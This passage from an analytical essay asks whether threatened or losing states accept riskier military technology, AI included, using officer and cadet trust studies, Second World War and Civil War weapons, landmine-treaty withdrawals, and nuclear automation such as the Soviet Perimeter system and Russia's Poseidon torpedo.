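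He converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with the heaviest reducing trust by 0.31 compared with the lightest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with mixed human and machine control, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. A high contribution to the mission, which is what a losing force would need most, raised trust by only 0.05 compared with a medium one.

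Those results count against the expectation that a force will readily accept risks to other people. The officers cared a great deal about civilian deaths, at least in their stated answers. One officer would not field a system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save a couple of soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American troops.

Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more when adversaries also used it, as the public seems to do, but he found no such effect. Some officers were less confident in a technology that China had adopted, because China might also have learned how to counter it. Officers who expect to fight with a weapon can see this risk, which most of the public would miss.

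Danger may also make soldiers more cautious than civilians. Lushenko cites research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Horowitz's civilian respondents, by contrast, became more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect soldiers. The weapons and questions differed, but danger could easily shift soldiers' views in the opposite direction from what a survey of civilians would suggest.

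An officer may trust a system without agreeing to use it, or the reverse, as Lushenko warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). A commander with no better option might field a system while expecting it to fail, and an ally who looked only at surveys of trust would not expect the decision.

### From volunteers to commanders

Military training may change how people respond to AI, so results from the public may not hold for an army. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

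In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering correctly 77 per cent of the time during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public's score was hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. When Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, cadets were still less likely to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

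Some of the advisers, both human and AI, had supposedly gone through extensive testing and training, while others were still going through it. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent for the others. Civilian volunteers hardly distinguished between the two, so they may be a poor guide to how officers would treat an immature system, since officers may be more suspicious of it.

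But cadets and the public rejected correct advice from the AI at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent respectively. West Point's training seems not to have reduced this reluctance, so experiments with civilians may be more useful for studying distrust of good systems than for studying overconfidence in bad ones.

The cadets were not commanders and had no responsibility for anyone's life, and a ten-second limit is mild pressure. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey of senior officers could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis. The managers who became more cautious when a loss might bankrupt their company were at least imagining ruin. Players in the race experiment, which ran on Prolific, were competing for two pounds, and losing would not have changed their lives.

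An army's standards also depend on more than individual choices. Kahn and colleagues note that standing orders could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, as the Patriot crews had learned to do. Cadets who would have questioned the algorithm on their own might then follow it. Experiments that test people one at a time cannot show this, or what happens when a frightened president overrules a careful general.

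War games with teams of serving officers would be a more realistic test. Researchers could assign each team at random to a winning or losing side, offer every team the same system with the same known failure rate, and see which ones used it. They could also restore a losing team's position halfway through and check whether it went back to stricter rules for using the system. The officers still wouldn't face the personal consequences of a real defeat, such as prison.

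## Earlier weapons fielded or refused under threat

Leaders who expected prison or death if they lost have often had to choose between unproven weapons and defeat. German and Japanese leaders faced that choice in the last year of the Second World War, and people who think losing forces gamble usually cite them first. But strange weapons are easy to find among beaten countries, and winning sides field them too. The United States was close to victory in August 1945 when it dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, using a design that nobody had ever detonated. Its physicists trusted the simple mechanism enough to skip a full test. The weapons that threatened forces held back therefore matter as much as the ones they used.

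### Germany's wooden jet and its rocket

In July 1944, with Allied bombers wrecking German industry, the German air force began an emergency programme to build new fighters. One of them was the Heinkel He 162, a small jet made mostly of wood because metal was scarce. The air ministry issued its requirements in September, and the first prototype flew on 6 December. Four days later it broke up during a demonstration, killing its pilot. Bombing had destroyed the factory that made the usual glue, and the substitute damaged the wood, but production still went ahead.

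Germany built about 120 of these jets, which fought for only a few weeks in the spring of 1945 and had no noticeable effect on the war. The first unit to fly them lost 13 aircraft and ten pilots. The enemy shot down only about two of the aircraft, and engine failures and structural faults destroyed most of the others.

Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, backed the project, while Adolf Galland, who commanded its fighters, opposed it. This fits the idea that leaders have less to lose from a gamble than the officers below them. Göring killed himself in 1946 on the eve of his execution, while Galland went on to advise the Argentine air force. But Galland also had a professional objection, because Germany already had a better jet, the Messerschmitt 262, and he wanted German factories to concentrate on it. He may have opposed the new aircraft because he expected less from it, rather than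 because he feared its failures more.

The V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, is weaker evidence of desperation than people often assume, because the German army had been working on rockets since the early 1930s and Hitler approved mass production in December 1942, when Germany still held most of Europe. The prospect of defeat did influence how the army used the missile. Many V-2s broke up in the air during trials in 1944, and the army began firing them at Paris and London that September while engineers were still working on the problem.

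By March 1945 the German army had fired about 3,000 V-2 rockets, each carrying roughly a tonne of explosive. The Royal Air Force had dropped well over twice that total weight on Duisburg in one day in October 1944. The rockets were too inaccurate to hit a particular factory or bridge. They killed several thousand people, most of them civilians, and by the usual estimates even more prisoners died building them. Germany might have delayed its defeat a little by spending the money on ordinary fighter aircraft.

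Germany also rejected a risky weapon, a piloted version of the V-1 flying bomb that it developed in 1944. The pilot would almost certainly have died in the attack. Germany built about 175 and found volunteers to fly them, but never used them in combat. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the commander of the unit that would have used them persuaded Hitler to drop the idea in March 1945, when the Allies were already at the Rhine.

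### Japan's suicide aircraft

Japan made the opposite choice. Its navy began organised suicide attacks on 25 October 1944, during the battle of Leyte Gulf, and sank an American escort carrier that day. By the end of the war some 3,800 pilots had died in such attacks, killing around 7,000 Allied sailors and sinking several dozen ships, none larger than an escort carrier. Between one in seven and one in five of the pilots hit a ship. The attacks did far more military damage than the He 162 but did not stop the invasion of Okinawa.

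Most kamikaze pilots flew ordinary aircraft, so the weapon was not immature. Japan knew exactly what it would lose in each attack. Hitting ships in any other way had also become much harder, because Japan's remaining pilots had little training and American defences had improved greatly.

Suppose that 100 aircraft on a conventional mission hit two ships and lose half their number. If the survivors keep flying at the same rates of success and loss until none are left, they will make about 200 flights in total and hit four ships. If the same 100 aircraft make suicide attacks and one in seven succeeds, they will hit about 14. In this invented example the pilots die either way, so a commander could choose suicide attacks without being any more willing to lose pilots. In the inequality G > k × R, G has risen because the alternative has become so poor, just as G rose when jamming brought down piloted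 drones.

Japan also built a new weapon for suicide attacks, the Ohka, a rocket-powered bomb with a pilot inside. It went from proposal to combat in about seven months. A bomber had to carry it to within a few miles of its target, and on its first mission, in March 1945, American fighters shot down all 18 bombers before they got that close. The Ohka sank only one ship outright. Conventional aircraft used the same way worked better, which supports the view that a force short of time does best with equipment it already has.

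Attack drones with guidance software can now do the job of a suicide pilot. This avoids the pilot's death, which had made the German leadership hesitate, but the software may target a hospital ship that a pilot would have recognised.

### The nerve agents that Germany never used

Germany had a more frightening weapon than any of these, the nerve agent tabun. It had produced some 12,000 tons by the end of the war, according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*. The Allies had nothing like it, yet Germany lost the war without using it on the battlefield. Moral scruples were probably not the reason, since the same government was murdering people with poison gas in its camps.

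Hitler discussed gas in May 1943 with Speer and Otto Ambros, the chemist who ran I.G. Farben's chemical warfare work. HistoryNet recounts from Speer's memoirs that Ambros warned that the Allies could make much more mustard gas than Germany could. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had reason to think other countries also knew about it, because the chemistry had appeared in publications and patents.

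Gas warfare came up again in August 1944, after the Allies had landed in Normandy. Ambros testified, in a trial transcript published by the history site PHDN, that the Nazi leaders Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann wanted to use gas, and that he and Speer again opposed it. Ambros was on trial at Nuremberg for war crimes and had good reason to present himself as a moderating influence, and Speer's memoirs were not disinterested either. Another part of the trial record, from the Mazal Library, does give Ambros some credit for dissuading Hitler.

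Historians have other explanations for why Germany did not use gas in battle. Those in the University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* include Hitler's experience of British gas, which temporarily blinded him in October 1918, and his likely fear of reprisals. Hermann Göring said at Nuremberg that the army, short of fuel, depended on horses for transport, and that no gas mask would fit a horse.

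If Göring was right, losing made Germany more cautious by making gas more dangerous to its own side. Fear of reprisals would have had a similar effect, because by 1944 Allied bombers could reach almost any German city and a gas war would probably have killed huge numbers of Germans. R in the inequality was enormous and had grown as the war went badly. Germany's leaders could therefore reject gas and still risk using a wooden jet whose failures killed mainly its pilots.

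The decision also depended partly on Ambros's mistaken suggestion that the Allies might have nerve agents. If Hitler had known they did not, he might have used tabun and risked retaliation with older gases. A losing government therefore may not always hold back its worst weapons, and an enemy that wants it to hold back has a reason to make the threat of retaliation believable.

### The Union Army and the repeating rifle

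In the American Civil War, the Union army was slow to adopt faster-loading rifles that worked, even though it was under threat. In 1861 most of its infantry carried muzzle-loaders, which soldiers had to reload through the barrel after each shot. Breech-loaders, which take a cartridge at the rear, were faster to load, and repeaters such as the Spencer could fire seven shots before reloading. The Union lost several major battles in the first two years of the war but still equipped most of its infantry with muzzle-loaders.

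Brigadier General James Ripley, the Union army's chief of ordnance, is traditionally blamed for its slow adoption of repeating weapons. HistoryNet says he sabotaged their introduction. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Ordnance Bureaus* suggests that the Union might have won in two or three years instead of four if its leaders had taken these weapons more seriously at the start.

The military historian Richard Faulkner is less critical of Ripley. He told Task & Purpose that the army was growing from 16,000 men to more than a million, and that money and supply caused the delay more than doctrine did. Ripley had practical reasons in late 1861 for not buying Spencers and another repeater, the Henry. An army short of rifles has good reason to prefer one that many factories can make and that uses common ammunition. Horowitz used the same episode to illustrate distrust of a technology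 that works, but if Faulkner is right, the Union could have bought few repeaters even if it had trusted them completely.

The Union eventually bought more than 12,000 Spencer rifles and about 90,000 of the shorter carbines, according to Rock Island Auction. The carbines began to arrive only in October 1863, after the victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg and after Ripley had left his post. Adoption therefore sped up as the Union's position improved, contrary to the gambling argument, though the factory also needed time to expand.

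The Confederacy had a much weaker navy than the Union and was trying to break a blockade. It used the *H. L. Hunley*, a hand-cranked submarine that had already sunk twice, drowning 13 men. In February 1864 the *Hunley* became the first submarine to sink a warship, but it then sank a third time, killing all eight crew, and the blockade continued. The contrast with the Union favours the gambling argument, although a blockaded navy also had more use for a submarine than a blockading one. And the Union was never in danger of conquest, so its caution is weak evidence of how it would have behaved if it had been.

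### Desperation and attacks on civilians

Individual cases can support almost any theory, so it helps to compare many wars. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) asked why governments so often attack civilians when law and morality forbid it and it may not work. He studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), his data cover 100 wars and include low, medium and high estimates of the civilian deaths for each country involved. They also record, as a yes or no, whether there is evidence that a government targeted civilians directly.

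Downes used multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The two factors that stood out as making governments more likely to attack civilians were a desire to annex territory and desperation, after a long war of attrition, to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, a review of Downes's later book and another, notes that desperation had this effect on democracies and non-democracies alike. This is hard to square with Goemans's view that mixed regimes are the ones that gamble. Kinsella considers the effect of desperation decisively proved, but that is too strong a conclusion for a study of this kind, because long wars differ from short ones in many ways that are hard to measure.

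*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011), a statistical analysis of wars between 1900 and 2003, also found more intentional killing of civilians in long wars and wars of attrition. It found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than countries that had not.

But a state can be desperate without losing. Downes's own case study is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, which contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. Britain was on the winning side but, like losing states, was fighting a long war with very heavy casualties. On this evidence, the number of soldiers a country has lost may predict its behaviour better than the position of the front line.

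Deliberately attacking civilians also differs from fielding a weapon that might hit them by accident. A government willing to starve civilians will probably tolerate more mistakes from targeting software, but Downes did not test that. His results do not establish that k falls either. He argues that attacking civilians lets a state keep fighting while limiting its losses, and may force the enemy to give up. A government could therefore care as much about foreign civilians as it did at the start of the war and still attack them because it saw more to gain.

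### Which countries acquired drones

Drones are closer to military AI. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and used it to compare countries' motives with their abilities. Countries facing threats such as territorial disputes and terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones.

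In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied only armed drones, from 1994 to 2019. They found that countries seeking status were more likely to pursue them, so security threats were not the only motive. Regime type made no significant difference through 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the researchers attribute to China's arrival as an exporter.

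Adoption can therefore rise because a new supplier appears, even if no buyer is in more danger than before. The same could happen with AI if a major producer began selling cheap targeting software.

Neither study measured how much risk a country accepted. The drones of those years mostly had remote pilots, and a country that bought one after other forces had flown it for a decade took little risk. A territorial dispute is also a much smaller threat than losing a war. The results support the claim that threatened countries want more military technology, but leave open whether those countries test it less.

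### Leaving the landmine ban

In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia and none was at war. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A mine is like a crude autonomous weapon because it attacks whoever steps on it without any further human decision, and it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025.

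Finland plans to buy a million landmines for 100 million euros, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). It had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the decision to Russia rebuilding its forces near NATO's northern flank.

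These countries dropped a limit on a dangerous weapon because they feared losing a future war, which is one kind of strategic pressure, but they may not have become more tolerant of the danger. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, found several causes for the Finnish decision, including political changes in Finland and the United States, but gave most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine. If Finland's generals now expect mines to stop more Russian soldiers than they expected in 2012, G has risen.

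Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, objects to the plan because it endangers civilians. Finland would lay the mines on its own soil, so many of those civilians would be Finns. For a government, accepting this danger to its own voters is different from ignoring harm to foreigners. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided in 2025 to stay in the mine ban treaty, so the threat alone did not determine whether a country left.

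The treaty's rules encourage states to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the country is at war by then, when the war ends. Ukraine has declared the treaty "suspended" for the duration of its war, but Global Rift notes that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. A threatened state that wants to use mines lawfully therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same clause would give threatened states the same incentive, so their departure might reflect legal planning more than panic.

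Mines are also a poor guide to how states treat unproven technology, because armies have known for a century how mines fail. Zaghloul points out that Finland is campaigning for international controls on AI while it rearms with mines. These policies can be consistent, since a government may want a familiar weapon for its own defence and still fear an unfamiliar one in the hands of others.

### Weapons that can change after fielding

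The greatest difference between these weapons and AI is that engineers can change software after a force has started using it. Fixing a He 162 built with bad glue meant rebuilding the aircraft. The American Mark 14 torpedo had three faults when the United States entered the war in December 1941. It ran too deep, its magnetic trigger was unreliable, and its contact trigger often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The navy did not correct the last fault until the autumn of 1943.

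Suppose a weapon fails 20 times in its first 100 uses. If nobody can repair it, 1,000 uses will produce about 200 failures. If engineers can update its software after every 100 uses, and each update halves the failure rate, the total falls to about 40. Half of those failures come in the first 100 uses, which a force with time to spare could carry out on a test range. A losing force would suffer them in battle, but fielding the weapon early would still be far less risky than if the faults were permanent. Early fielding of AI is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than early fielding of a jet.

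The benefit depends on someone noticing and reporting the failures. The Mark 14 took so long to fix partly because the navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the submarine crews for missing. A drone that crashes may leave no record of why, and a drone that hits the wrong house behind enemy lines may look like a success to the unit that launched it. If no one reports the failures in the example, the total stays at 200, however quickly the engineers could have fixed them. A retreating army will probably keep worse records than a secure one, so it may improve its software more slowly at the time it most relies on that software.

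Updates can also introduce new faults. A bad update could disable every drone in an army at once, or make them all mistake the same friendly vehicle for a target, whereas a badly glued wing brought down one aircraft at a time. Earlier test results may no longer hold once engineers change the software, so an army that updates its drones every week may never have a fully tested version in service, even if it tested the first one thoroughly.

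A force can also turn off an autonomous function much more easily than it can clear a minefield or end a gas war, but that helps little if the system might start a wider war on its first day.

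## Nuclear powers that doubt they could retaliate

The argument that insecure forces accept more risk from machines is clearest for nuclear weapons, where a single malfunction could do the most harm. A country can feel pressure to accept that risk without losing a war, if it fears that an enemy could destroy its weapons, or kill everyone authorized to fire them, before it could retaliate.

A country keeps its second-strike capability only if some of its weapons survive an attack, someone is alive to order a launch, and the order reaches the weapons. Automation could help with each of these. Software that detects an enemy launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide. An automatic relay can pass on a launch order after the command posts are destroyed. Uncrewed aircraft and submarines can stay out longer than crewed ones, so an enemy is less likely to catch them at base. The longest missions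 by the American B-2 bomber have lasted about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80.

### Why doubt makes automation attractive

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country doubts it could retaliate without autonomous systems, the more attractive those systems will look. A country that trusts its arsenal gains little from their extra speed and may not think the speed is worth the risk of an accident.

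As a hypothetical example, suppose that an enemy sure of escaping retaliation would have a 10 per cent chance of attacking during a crisis, and that this chance falls in proportion as retaliation becomes more likely. An automated launch system makes retaliation more likely, but has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis.

| State | Chance it could retaliate | Chance of being attacked | Chance of a mistaken launch | Chance of nuclear war |
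|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, no automation | 95% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Secure, automated | 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Insecure, no automation | 30% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Insecure, automated | 80% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Automation more than doubles the chance of nuclear war for the secure state but cuts it by more than half for the insecure one. Both states fear a mistaken launch equally, so they have the same k in the inequality G > k × R and differ only in G. Horowitz and colleagues write that insecure states may be "more accepting of risk". Most of their reasons concern what such a state would gain, although the phrase suggests a lower k.

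Doubt about retaliation can also affect how sensitive a country makes its warning systems. A country that might lose its whole arsenal in a first strike has more reason to fear missing a real attack than one that could retaliate whatever happened, which can more safely ignore a doubtful warning. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks, and American officials more about false alarms. China has invested heavily in decision-support software, partly to detect a disarming attack sooner.

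A government that doubts it could retaliate might put its forces on higher alert or delegate authority to launch, even if the doubt is unjustified. To destroy a country's missile submarines, an attacker would have to find all of them, keep contact, and bring weapons within range of each at about the same time. Some analysts fear that AI will let navies track every submarine, but Horowitz and colleagues think such an attack would be much harder than the alarming accounts suggest.

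*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article with Horowitz again as lead author, repeats the claim and adds little new evidence for it. Horowitz still expects states with more confidence in their second strike to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, all else being equal, but he calls this "an empirical question" that the years ahead will help to answer. He also doubts that even a military afraid of losing its leaders would fully automate its early warning.

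### How Perimeter probably worked

The best historical test is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Most accounts agree on the outline. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would switch the system on. Sensors would monitor for the light, radiation, pressure and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an explosion and the system could not reach the General Staff for a set period, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers would fire communication rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch codes to the missiles below.

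The main dispute is over how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, described a nearly automatic system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures", then the equipment formed the launch order and the missiles fired without any help from their local crews. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible.

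Blair's strongest evidence was a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communication rocket, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. The missile then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart. The test showed that the relay worked, but tracking the missiles could not reveal whether a person or a machine would give the order in a war.

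Viktor Surikov, a senior Soviet missile engineer and one of the designers, said that the fully automatic version never existed. He told interviewers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study, that he and his staff had designed sensors to launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. His director and the Communist Party official in charge of the arms industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of another general, and the trigger "was never realized".

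These accounts are partly compatible if the Soviet Union built the rockets and the bunker but left the last step to people. Surikov's version still rests only on his memory of his own rejected design, and the interviewer wrote the summary of it from notes.

If Surikov was right, the case supports both sides of the argument. He also said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an American attack and respond effectively. Horowitz and his co-authors think this kind of doubt makes automation tempting, and it did tempt an engineer and a party official. But the country's most senior soldier refused to hand over the decision, as the argument from control would lead us to expect. Surikov added that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, which was a frightening answer to the same doubt but needed no automation.

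### A machine that let leaders wait

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, but in the table above, automation helps the insecure state only by deterring an enemy that knows about it. According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who receives an uncertain warning has to use the missiles or risk losing them. If retaliation will follow even after the leader's death, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real.

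Suppose leaders without Perimeter would launch in response to one false alarm in ten, and leaders with it would launch in response to one in a hundred. Perimeter would then make an accidental war less likely as long as its own chance of misfiring during a false alarm was below about 9 per cent. Nobody outside Russia knows the true figures. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, when the General Staff would have switched the system on.

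In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. That alarm alone should not have triggered Perimeter, because Perimeter's sensors detected explosions rather than launches. A system that launched missiles in response to satellite warnings would have been much more dangerous.

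Software could also increase the fear that had led a government to rely on it. The KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what their leaders already believed about American intentions, so the program's results confirmed those beliefs. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders trained as engineers may have found its numbers especially convincing. Insecurity led these leaders to trust the program too much, so they may have taken a risk without seeing it.

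The United States also worried about losing its leaders, but relied more on people. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's sensors checked for much the same conditions. Doubt about whether leaders would survive can therefore lead a country to delegate launch authority to officers as well as to automate. An officer with that authority may be more or less dangerous than a machine, depending on the officer.

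### Poseidon in 2026

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, more than 20 metres long, that could in theory cross an ocean. When President Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in 2018, he presented it as a response to American missile defences, which Russian leaders feared could help neutralise their nuclear deterrent. This motive fits the argument well.

The project's slow pace fits less well. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine Russia designed from the start to carry Poseidon, put to sea for trials on 17 August 2026. Construction had begun in 2014, and the navy was supposed to receive it in 2020. Putin said in October 2025 that, in a test, the torpedo had started its reactor after a submarine launch for the first time. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*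 (2026), trials were still going on a year later, and Russian experts expected the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030. Russia may yet field Poseidon before it is reliable, but it has spent at least a decade developing and testing the torpedo, so the project is not an example of a state skipping tests out of fear.

It is also unclear how autonomous Poseidon is. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it could select its own target. A Russian source had suggested that it might use AI to evade pursuers, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to follow a simple and fairly direct route. A person would still decide to launch it. The greater danger may come after launch, because Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland at its reported top speed of 70 knots. Radio works badly under water, so if the two sides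 agreed to stop fighting on the first day, Russia might be unable to recall the torpedo.

Poseidon would add only a little to Russia's ability to retaliate, because it can hit ships and coasts but not missile silos or command posts far inland. Western analysts also think Russia probably exaggerates Poseidon's abilities, according to Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026). Exaggerating makes sense if Russia wants the weapon partly to frighten other countries, and Russia has advertised it, unlike the builders of Perimeter, who did not advertise theirs.

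### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States has one of the most secure nuclear arsenals in the world, and its stated policy has been cautious. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is stricter than American policy on conventional weapons. Britain and France, which both keep missile submarines at sea, made a similar commitment that year.

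Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because faster and stealthier weapons were shortening the time available to react. They recommended automation because they thought the American deterrent was becoming less secure, which supports the link between doubt and automation. The government did not follow their advice, evidently because it did not share enough of their doubt.

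China is harder to reconcile with this argument. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and, on Saalman's account, more fear of a disarming strike, so the argument implies that it should have been the more reluctant of the two. China may have agreed because it has been dealing with its doubts by building many more weapons. A state that can afford more missiles and submarines has less need to rely on risky software. The statement also placed few limits on China. It contained no inspections, and it left both countries free to use AI for early warning, where a mistake could mislead the humans in control.

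Russia did not join these commitments. That fits the argument, since Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to accept such limits. But a state can also refuse an agreement because it distrusts the other side or wants something in return.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Horowitz suggests that nuclear powers that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea "or even Pakistan", might find automation more tempting. This is conjecture, since neither country is publicly known to have let a machine decide whether to launch.

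A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 says that if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". That could describe a machine like Perimeter, but it could just as easily describe standing orders to officers, as in the American system. North Korea also announced in 2023 that it had tested an underwater nuclear drone, though outsiders doubt many of its claims. Both the law and the drone suit a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy in one attack, and a government that wants to deter such an attack.

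Pakistan has a stronger neighbour, India, and little territory in which to hide its missiles, yet in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. This shows that a vulnerable state may prefer banning a military technology to rushing to adopt it. But Pakistan's position concerned conventional weapons, on which India could probably outspend it, so it shows little about how Pakistan would run its nuclear forces.

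### Leaders who distrust their officers

A ruler may also automate nuclear forces out of fear of a coup. Machines would let a few loyal people control the weapons, and no officer could refuse an order or turn the weapons against the regime. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that autocracies might accept more dangerous uses of AI for this reason. A ruler could have this motive even with hundreds of missiles safely at sea.

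The two motives favour different designs. A state that fears losing its leaders wants the launch order to go out without them, while a ruler who fears a coup wants no launch without the ruler's approval. The version of Perimeter with duty officers gave a few subordinates the power to start a nuclear war if their superiors went silent. That design seems to reflect fear of an American strike more than distrust of Soviet officers. Distrust could have played a larger part in the version Blair describes, which bypassed commanders in the field.

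### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also automate its weapons to win a dispute. A threat against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to make believable because carrying it out could be suicidal, and the enemy knows it. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly make it impossible for a state to back down. Even a state with a perfectly secure arsenal could want this advantage.

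*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft. Some then read that Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. Others read that a computer would launch a nuclear strike automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

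In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, without NATO having crossed the line, by over 13 points. When the threat was automated, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 per cent for the non-automated one. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Most of the results held, but the automated threat no longer made people significantly less willing to defy Russia.

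The third experiment involved 117 members of the British parliament. Automation raised their estimate of the risk of mistaken use by only 1.6 points, which was not significant, and hardly changed how likely they thought Russia was to carry out the threat. Yet it made them about 9 points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

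Leaders who fear mistaken use may refuse to install a system that could start a war they do not want. But a leader trying to frighten an enemy may welcome the enemy's fear of mistaken use, because the enemy can reduce the danger by giving way early and ending the crisis.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much the leader has to lose. Suppose automation really did make an enemy 9 percentage points more likely to back down, and a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as winning the dispute would be good. Automating the threat would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.09 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,100, to the risk of nuclear war. The British public's estimate of the added risk was more than 100 times that. A leader who expected to lose power and perhaps die after backing down would accept a higher risk, much as losing leaders do in Goemans and Fey's model.

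The participants were all on the side being threatened, so the experiments cannot show whether an insecure state would be more willing to automate its own weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz also told them that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis that would be hard to confirm, because outsiders cannot see what software will do. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that has automated its weapons but cannot prove it to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The other driver does not know that the first can no longer swerve.

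## Ukraine and Russia, 2022 to 2026

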